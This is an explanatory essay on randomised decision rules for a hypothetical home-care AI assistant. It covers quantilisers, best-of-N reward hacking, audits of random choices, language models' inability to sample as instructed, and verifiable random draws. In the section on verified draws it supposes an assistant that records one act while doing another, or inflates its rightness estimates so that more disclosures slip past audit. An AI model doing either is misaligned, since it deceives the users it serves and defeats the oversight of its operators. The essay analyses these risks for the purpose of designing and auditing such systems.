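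A quantiliser is not an inclusive random rule. In the example, it never tells the nurse, although that is right to degree 0.6, and it sometimes locks the doors, even if the designer knows this is entirely wrong. When it draws among several acts, their relative chances depend on how often carers do each one, not on how right each one is. It randomises because the measure might be mistaken, whereas Peterson's agent randomises even when it knows the degrees exactly.

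The bound comes only from the limit on each act's probability, so a gradualist could use it too. The assistant would start from the proportional rule, cap each act at ten times its reference probability, and divide what is left among the other acts in proportion to their degrees. With D's degree at 0.9, D gets a probability of 1 per cent, A 49.5, B 39.6 and C 9.9. The expected harm is again at most ten times that of the carers, and every partly right act that carers sometimes do keeps some chance of being chosen. The average degree of rightness is lower, as with any rule that often selects B and C.

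| Rule | Chance of D when it wrongly scores 0.9 (%) | Chance of a wrong act when 1,000 of them score 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 100 | 0 |
| Equal chances | 25 | 99.7 |
| Proportional | 37.5 | 87 |
| Proportional, threshold of 0.05 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 78.5 | 33 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional, capped at ten times the reference | 1 | 1 |

### When the bound is no help

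Ten times a small harm may be acceptable, but the bound depends on how harmful the reference policy is. If 2 per cent of carers would lock the doors, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 that overrates D locks them 20 per cent of the time. The bound is also weak when *q* is tiny. To reliably find a brilliant act that carers perform once in a million cases, the quantiliser needs a *q* of about one millionth, which allows a million times the reference policy's expected harm.

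MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If the assistant makes a new choice each day with *q* = 0.1 and the harms add up, the total is still at most ten times what the carers would have caused. But some harms depend on a combination of acts. The assistant might tell the daughter half of a secret on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, when neither half means anything alone. Each day's choice can make its half ten times as likely, so the complete disclosure can become 100 times as likely. A harm that takes six such steps could become a million times as likely.

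MIRI mentions another difficulty when the ordinary acts in the reference policy tend to have very good or very bad results. If carers do great good and great harm in roughly equal amounts, their policy is tolerable on balance, but a quantiliser could increase the harm tenfold without increasing the good.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee is useful. He divides an act's true value into the score and a hidden part the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −*k* under the reference policy, then the quantiliser's average true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose the reference policy scores 4 on average and its top tenth (*q* = 0.1) scores 10. With *k* = 0.5, the quantiliser guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, while imitating the reference policy guarantees 4 − 0.5 =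 3.5. With *k* = 1, the quantiliser guarantees 0 and imitation guarantees 3.

If the part of an act's value that the score misses can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee, because the policy's top-scoring acts might do large hidden harms that are offset by large hidden benefits from its other acts. If the score can understate an act's value by any amount but overstate it only up to a limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the policy or maximising the score.

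Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the system that maximised this score leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers learned from human demonstrations and beat the maximisers on true performance in all three tasks. But only one quantiliser, with *q* = 0.01 in the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee.

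### Softened optimisation in experiments

Much of the recent evidence comes from a method called best-of-N. A language model writes *N* answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. An answer must be among the *N* to be returned, so its chance of being returned is at most *N* times its chance of being written in a single sample. Best-of-10 therefore obeys the same bound as a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1. The bound weakens as *N* grows, just as a quantiliser's bound weakens as *q* shrinks.

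*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some cases best-of-N falls short of a good policy by at least an amount proportional to the reward model's typical error times the square root of *N*. In these cases, quadrupling the number of samples doubles the guaranteed minimum loss.

Khalaf and colleagues studied a softened version of best-of-*N* that draws among the *N* answers by softmax instead of taking the top one. They proved that, for a broad class of such methods, as optimisation gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. In the harmful case, it rises to a peak and then declines while the measured score keeps rising.

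A controlled test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a score that was accurate except near the top, where higher scores went to worse answers. With errors in only the top 5 per cent, softmax at the best temperature achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. A more realistic test used small reward models trained to predict the preferences of an established one. Well-chosen temperatures again avoided the decline in true reward, but when a small model consistently gave higher scores to worse answers, the best setting was not to optimise at all.

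The tuning method requires true scores for a sample of answers, which is feasible if a slower and more expensive judge can supply them. Nobody has such a judge for degrees of rightness, and a designer who had one could also use it to correct the measure.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe an alternative that keeps the system's choices statistically close to the reference model. With it, accuracy does not fall as *N* grows, but the method usually fails to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen *N*. They consider it too conservative, since it penalises every unusual answer alike, including the good ones. (Block also worked on the earlier method.)

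They instead lower each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it looks, then choose the answer with the highest adjusted score. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then measured how large its errors were on new ones. They tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best *N*, then at *N* = 512.

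| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helped a lot, but the system still maximises after correcting the scores, so this is not evidence for choosing by chance. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model altogether and chose the most familiar-looking answer.

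The closest experiment to a conflict of objectives is a robotics study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. At each step the model proposed up to 75 movements, and a simulator scored each one for safety and progress, weighted equally. The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator, ran 60 tasks ten times each, and counted how often the robot finished a task without breaking a safety rule.

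| Error in the simulator | Safe completion: top score, then softmax (%) | Runs with a violation: top score, then softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7, then 53.0 | 7.8, then 5.2 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8, then 52.2 | 9.5, then 7.2 |
| Noise in the positions of objects | 44.5, then 45.8 | 9.8, then 8.2 |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of runs safely and had violations in 10.3 per cent, so softmax helped only a little. Each figure comes from 600 runs, with a sampling error of about two percentage points for safe completion. The table uses a different, favourable temperature for each kind of error.

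The useful temperatures were also low for two of the three errors. With the setting in the first row, a movement is almost nine million times as likely to be chosen as one that scores one unit of the typical spread lower. A much softer setting, which makes it only 1.6 times as likely, lost most of the benefit. The proportional rule makes A only 1.25 times as likely as B, so these results support choosing among near-ties at the top much more than they support giving every partly right act a substantial chance.

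Khattar and colleagues also tried removing every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe before choosing the best of the rest. With noise in the positions, this filter still let through 95 unsafe choices with five candidates per decision and 161 with 75. A rule that forbids certain acts works only when those acts are recognised, and a larger search finds more unsafe acts that look safe.

### People who change their own scores

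Some errors are deliberate. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when people can alter the features those rules measure. The lender who tosses a coin to choose between two tests is one example, but chance can also reduce the incentive to cheat on a single test.

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose true score is at least 70. Admission is worth 1 to an applicant, and coaching raises a score without teaching anything, at a cost of 0.1 per point. If the college admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 gain by paying for coaching. If it raised the cut-off to 80, only applicants with true scores above 70 would find it worth reaching. The college would then admit the right people, but a student with a true score of 71 would have to spend 0.9 on useless coaching.

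A random rule can avoid this expense. If the chance of admission rises evenly from 0 at a score of 64 to 100 per cent at 76, each extra point is worth about 0.083 but costs 0.1, so nobody buys coaching. The drawback is that an applicant with 67 points has a 25 per cent chance of admission and one with 73 has only a 75 per cent chance.

The college also has a reason to abandon this rule. Once nobody uses coaching, no scores are inflated, and the college could admit everyone with at least 70 points. But applicants who expected this would go back to buying coaching. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that, in many natural cases with a single score, any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one is unstable in this way. It adds that some places legally require college admissions to be deterministic.

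The paper's remedy is to add noise to the measurement instead of the decision. Suppose the college sees each score only after a random error, spread evenly between −6 and 6, and admits everyone whose noisy score is at least 70. An applicant with 67 points again has a 25 per cent chance and one with 73 has a 75 per cent chance, so coaching still isn't worthwhile. But the college can't go back to the exact scores, because it never sees them. In practice, it could do something similar by limiting the information its admissions staff receive.

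The home-care assistant's case is harder, because people can lie to it with almost no effort or risk. Suppose the daughter falsely claims to be a trained nurse, which raises the measured degree of telling her from 0.15 to 0.45. Under the proportional rule, her chance of hearing about the pills rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Under a maximising rule, the lie works only if it lifts the measured degree above A's 0.75, in which case the assistant is certain to tell her. Spreading the chances more thinly would reduce the gain from each lie, but it would not deter someone who loses nothing by lying. The assistant would have to check her claim, or ignore claims that it can't check.

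## Whether choices made by chance can be monitored

To catch errors and lies like these, an operator has to check what the assistant actually does. If the assistant always chooses the most right act, an auditor can check each decision on its own by finding the act with the highest recorded degree and seeing whether the assistant did it. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post about government use of software, makes the general point that anyone can rerun a procedure and compare the results if it is public, involves no chance and has known inputs.

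Under the proportional rule, an assistant that works correctly does C (telling the daughter) one time in ten, so a single call to her doesn't show whether the assistant is working correctly. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in a law review article also called *Accountable Algorithms*, give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. If a decision follows from tails, nobody can show that it was improper. An auditor who sees only the acts therefore has to count them over many cases.

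The one exception is D (locking the doors), which the proportional rule never chooses, so a single locked door proves that something went wrong. Softmax gives every available act some chance, so it lacks this advantage unless the designer removes D first.

### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose the assistant should do C in 10 per cent of cases, but a fault has raised its chance to 15 per cent. The auditor wants a test that wrongly accuses a correct assistant only 5 per cent of the time and detects the fault 80 per cent of the time. If *p* is the correct chance and *q* the faulty one, the usual approximation for the number of decisions is

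*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²

which comes to about 316. In that many cases, a correct assistant would tell about 32 daughters and the faulty one about 47, and the auditor would raise the alarm at 43.

| Faulty chance of C (correct chance: 10%) | Decisions needed | Extra daughters told by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86 | 9 |
| 15% | 316 | 16 |
| 12% | 1,860 | 37 |
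| 11% | 7,250 | 72 |

Halving the size of the fault roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, so small faults do more damage before anyone can detect them. An operator with 1,000 such cases a month would need about ten days to detect a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, but more than seven months to detect a rise from 10 to 11. If the auditor doesn't know the correct chance and can only compare one year with the next, detecting the rise to 15 per cent takes more decisions, about 690 in each year.

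These figures assume that C should have had the same chance in every case. But one user skips vitamins and another skips insulin, so the degrees of rightness differ, and so do the chances. Closely matching cases may be rare. If the assistant records the chance it gave C each time, the auditor can still add up those chances to get the expected number of disclosures. For example, 200 cases at 5 per cent and 100 at 20 per cent should produce about 30.

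A correct overall rate can hide errors that cancel out. An assistant might tell 15 per cent of the daughters who keep complaining and 5 per cent of an equally large group who don't, when the right figure for both is 10. The auditor has to test the groups separately to find this. Testing 20 groups would give at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time, even if the assistant worked perfectly. Reducing that to 5 per cent requires a stricter test in each group, with about 580 decisions per group and 11,700 in total. Asking the assistant about the same user again doesn't help if it makes only one draw per case.

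### Whether language models follow stated probabilities

An auditor who counts acts might also find that the assistant never chose at random. Experiments show that language models are usually not well suited to choosing by chance, even though software produces their words by random sampling.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, told four models to answer 1 with a stated probability and otherwise 0. They tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent, 100 times each. Every model's frequency of 1s differed from the stated probability by about 20 percentage points on average. This was not because the models misunderstood probabilities, since one of them, Llama 3.1, was good at recognising whether 100 flips from an ordinary program could have come from a coin with a given bias.

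Llama's average error fell from 25 points to 12 when the instruction gave the probabilities of both answers instead of only one, but the best wording varied between models. Asking for more reasoning before the answer did not reliably help.

Reasoning can remove what little randomness there was. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models two options and nine stated probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent. He varied the options' letters and order. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, four of the six always chose the likelier option, including Qwen3.8 in all 3,840 of its replies. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely option in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

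Given chances of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, an assistant that behaved like this would maximise by always doing A (reminding the user), although its designer had told it to choose by chance. This is an extrapolation, since Foster's models had only two options. But in Yang and Zhang's *Failure to Mix* (2025), models also failed to mix when they had calculated the probability themselves. In a problem about DNA data, all five models correctly worked out that they should choose one option 40 per cent of the time, but then almost never chose it.

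Models can also fail to choose with equal probability when told to. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who knew how often the model inspected each server could have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time by attacking the one it inspected least. If the model had chosen with equal probability, the attacker would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

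The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may make this worse. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, a reasoning version of the model OLMo gave the digit 3 a 69 per cent probability. The version before that training gave no digit more than 14 per cent.

Overall frequencies can also look right when a system isn't mixing at all. In one of Foster's games, where both options were equally good, Gemma 4 chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each option first half the time, so each was chosen 50 per cent of the time. These totals were consistent with flips of a fair coin, even though an auditor who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

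### What improves the draws

In tests by Foster and by Gu and colleagues, raising the sampling temperature did not bring the models to the stated probabilities. Showing a model its earlier choices brings the frequencies closer to the target, but the model then tends to fill quotas, so an opponent can start to predict its next choice. When Foster asked for one option a third of the time, 44 of Gemma 4's 48 sequences of ten choices contained that option exactly three times, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws.

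Xiao and colleagues adapted a statistical method called rejection sampling. An ordinary program proposes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the model decides whether to accept it. To make 1 come up 40 per cent of the time, the model should accept every 0 and two thirds of the 1s. If it accepts 10 percentage points too many of the 1s, they make up about 43 per cent of the accepted answers, so the error shrinks from 10 points to about 3. In the experiments, the method more than halved the error in most cases, and Llama's error fell from about 20 points to 6.

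Supplying a random number works better. Foster let the models request a random number between 0 and 1 and decide how to use it. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column shows the error that perfect draws would produce by chance alone. It is larger for the first three models because Foster asked them fewer questions.

| Model | Reasoning only | With random numbers | Perfect draws |
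|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A model that always took the more likely option, and split its choices evenly when the two were equally likely, would have an average error of 15.4 points. So the figures for reasoning alone are no better than we would expect without any mixing.

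Gu and colleagues also found that sufficiently large models could use a supplied random number to make the right choice, including when choosing among four directions with chances of 20, 40, 30 and 10 per cent. Letting a model write its own sampling program was less reliable. The system that ran the programs apparently gave each one the same hidden starting value, so runs kept returning the same number. Telling models to use the current time as the starting value helped, but not all of them did so, and requests made at almost the same moment could still give similar results.

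### Matching the spread of human answers

A designer might prefer to base the assistant's probabilities on what people would do. If 60 per cent of experienced carers would keep the user's secret and 35 per cent would tell the nurse, the assistant could choose those acts with the same probabilities. Xiao and colleagues cite research on simulated opinion polls by Meister and others, in which models could summarise how a group's answers were distributed but could not reliably produce answers with that distribution. The coin flips showed the same gap.

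A designer who wants the model's choices to vary as carers' choices do should therefore ask the model to estimate the share of carers who would choose each act, and make the random draw some other way. But as with a quantiliser, the chances would reflect what carers do, not how right each act is, and the model's estimates could be wrong.

### Leaving the draw to separate code

Giving a model access to random numbers is not enough if it may ignore them. Lingyu Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to produce random choices. Foster tested six models that could all request random numbers in a game that called for randomising. Gemma 4 requested one in 98 per cent of its decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7 per cent when one prize was two or four times as large. Foster estimates that an opponent could gain between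 4 and 14 per cent by exploiting four of the six models.

The home-care assistant's designer can avoid both problems by using the language model only to estimate the degrees of rightness. Separate code then applies the proportional rule and makes the draw. The model doesn't have to simulate a random choice, and it cannot override the result if the rest of the system carries out only the act that the code selects.

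The code can also record the degrees, the chances, the random number and the act, so that an auditor can again check a single decision. If the chances are 50, 40 and 10 per cent and the random number is 0.93, the act must be C, because C covers the interval from 0.9 to 1. If C instead has a chance of 15 per cent, the auditor can see this in the first record and no longer needs 316 decisions to discover it.

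Without such records, outsiders could sometimes read a model's probabilities directly, because some providers publish the probability of each possible next word. But *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that this access is disappearing. In July 2026 tests of four leading laboratories, only one provider still let researchers measure frontier models' probabilities. These probabilities are also hard to interpret if a model reasons first, because it may have settled on a choice before stating it.

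The remaining question is whether the random number was really random. An operator who wants to tell a particular daughter could repeat the draw until C comes up, which would take ten attempts on average, and keep only the last record. Kroll and colleagues point out that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. If an operator did this in 1 per cent of cases, the share of C would rise from 10 to 10.9 per cent, and an auditor would need about 8,900 decisions to detect the change.

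### Making a draw that outsiders can check

Kroll and colleagues' remedy starts from a seed, a short random value from which software can calculate as many random-looking numbers as it needs. Anyone who has the seed can repeat the calculation and get the same numbers. But the operator must not be able to choose a convenient seed, and the daughter must not be able to learn the seed in advance.

A cryptographic commitment helps with both. The operator publishes a short code calculated from a secret value, and nobody can work out the value from the code. When the operator later reveals the value, anyone can check that it matches the code, and the operator cannot find a different value that would also match.

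Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes how airport security could select passengers for searches this way. For the home-care assistant, the steps would be:

1. Before the month begins, the operator picks a secret random value and publishes a commitment to it. It also commits to the code that turns degrees into acts.
2. After that, somebody generates a second random value in public, for example by rolling dice.
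3. The operator combines the two values into the month's seed.
4. For each case, the code calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and the case's permanent identifier, and uses it to select the act.
5. At the end of the month, the operator reveals its secret value. An auditor recalculates the seed, the number for each case and the act that should have followed.

The daughter can watch the dice but can't predict the result, because she doesn't know the secret value. The operator can't choose a secret value to get the acts it wants, because it has to commit to one before anyone rolls the dice. Running the code again doesn't change the result, since the same seed and case always give the same number.

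The identifier also has to be outside the operator's control. Otherwise the operator could file the same case under several identifiers and keep the most convenient result. Kroll and colleagues warn that if software takes random numbers from a list, an operator could get the results it wants by changing the order of the cases. Tying each random number to a case's identifier prevents this.

The second value can come from a source other than dice. The blog Educated Guesswork suggests one that people can verify, that nobody can predict and that no likely cheat controls. It mentions that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards, uses public numbers such as lottery results or the last digits of share prices to select volunteers for its nominating committee.

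If the assistant keeps one number for each case, revealing the secret value at the end of the month lets anyone who knows an open case's identifier calculate its number and predict how the assistant would respond to a change in the degrees. A verifiable random function avoids this problem. The operator has a secret key and publishes a matching public key before the dice roll. For each case, the function uses the secret key, the public random value and the identifier to produce a number and a short proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to confirm that this is the only number the function could have produced for that case, without learning anything about the numbers for other cases.

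An auditor may also have to check decisions without seeing health records. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the operator commit separately to the rule, the inputs and the outcome, then supply a zero-knowledge proof. This proves mathematically that the rule gives that outcome for those inputs, without revealing any of the three. In a dispute, a court can order the operator to open the commitments, and can assume the worst if the operator refuses.

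The main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. A post on an LSE blog explains that even if all of a lottery's code were published, nobody could confirm that the correct person had won. The government announced incorrect results for the 2012 visas because of programming errors. Some applicants also suspected that the government favoured its friends. This suspicion could expose winners to reprisals at home for supposedly having helped the United States, and a draw that anyone could verify would have protected them.

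### What a verified draw leaves unchecked

The proof shows only that the code applied the announced rule to the recorded degrees. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about verified software, which can match its specification even if the specification is unlawful or unwise. The proof also does not show that the assistant recorded every case or did what the code selected. The assistant could record that the code selected a reminder to the user, then phone the daughter anyway.

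The most serious gap is that an auditor cannot easily check the degrees of rightness assigned to the acts. An assistant could tell more daughters without interfering with the draw, by raising its estimate for C from 0.15 to 0.24. The chance of C would then rise from 10 to 15 per cent, and every draw would still pass the check. The auditor would have to show that telling the daughter is right to degree 0.15 and not 0.24, although two honest people could easily disagree by more than that. The same change would not affect a maximising rule, which depends only on the order of the acts, so an auditor would need to check only which act is most right.

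One partial check is to run the assistant on many simulated cases before anyone uses it. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes judging an AI system by the whole range of results its decisions could produce rather than by single decisions. An operator would use the simulations to estimate how often the system breaks a constraint and how bad its worst results are, and approve it only if both figures are within set limits.

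Simulation solves the problem of rare cases, because a designer can generate thousands of similar ones. An auditor could also change one detail, such as how often the daughter complains, and see whether the degrees change when they shouldn't. But somebody has to invent realistic cases and decide which results count as bad, and deciding that again requires a judgement about what is right. Duffey's paper is a single-author preprint, so it is better evidence that such a test is conceivable than that it works.

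### Explaining a bad draw

If the assistant tells a user's daughter about the pills, the user will want to know why. An assistant that chose the act that seemed most right can give that judgement as its reason, and the user can dispute it. After a random draw, the assistant can explain why telling her had a 10 per cent chance, but it has no further reason for having told her. If it is honest, it will also admit that it considered keeping the secret far more right.

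Kroll and colleagues hold that anyone reviewing a random procedure must ask why it needed chance and whether the draw served that purpose. A tax authority has a good answer for someone it selects for an audit, since tax cheats could prepare if they knew whom it would choose. An unsuccessful visa applicant can also be given a good answer, because there were too few visas for everyone. The assistant has a weaker answer for the user, because the daughter was not competing with anyone for a scarce good and there was no opponent to keep guessing. It could say only that the reasons for telling her deserved some influence, even though they were much weaker than the reasons against.

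Leaving the draw out of the explanation would be misleading, because giving only the reasons for telling the daughter would suggest that those reasons had outweighed the others. The assistant should state the chances of each act and, if the user asks, provide the proof that the draw was fair.

The operator chose a rule under which some users would draw C, although nobody controlled which ones. In 1,000 separate cases, the probability of no disclosure is less than one in a trillion trillion. If a disclosure was wrong, the operator cannot excuse it as bad luck, just as a factory cannot excuse the injuries from a product it knew would injure one customer in ten.

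With a single user, luck seems to matter more. Suppose two operators use the same rule, but only one has a user who draws C. Philosophers call this moral luck. Both operators made the same choice and seem equally open to criticism for it, but only one owes its user an apology and perhaps compensation. If the rule was defensible, that operator may owe the user help without having done anything blameworthy. Either way, whoever approved the degrees and the rule has to answer for them, and the operator's records should name that person.

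### What the law requires operators to record

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and requires the companies that provide or use them to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties do not yet apply, and they would cover a home-care assistant only if it counted as high-risk, for example as part of certain medical devices. The Act does not specifically require logs to record degrees of rightness, chances or random seeds, so a log that complies with it might still be useless for checking a draw.

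The EU's data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If telling the daughter counts as such a decision, an explanation would probably have to mention the draw to be meaningful.

The same law limits how long an operator may keep personal data, which makes slow audits difficult. An operator with 500 comparable cases a month that deletes its logs after six months never has more than 3,000 to examine. That is enough to detect a rise in disclosures from 10 to about 11.6 per cent, but not to 11. Recording the chances and the random numbers reduces the need for such counts. The operator may be able to keep these records longer if it removes everything that could identify the user.
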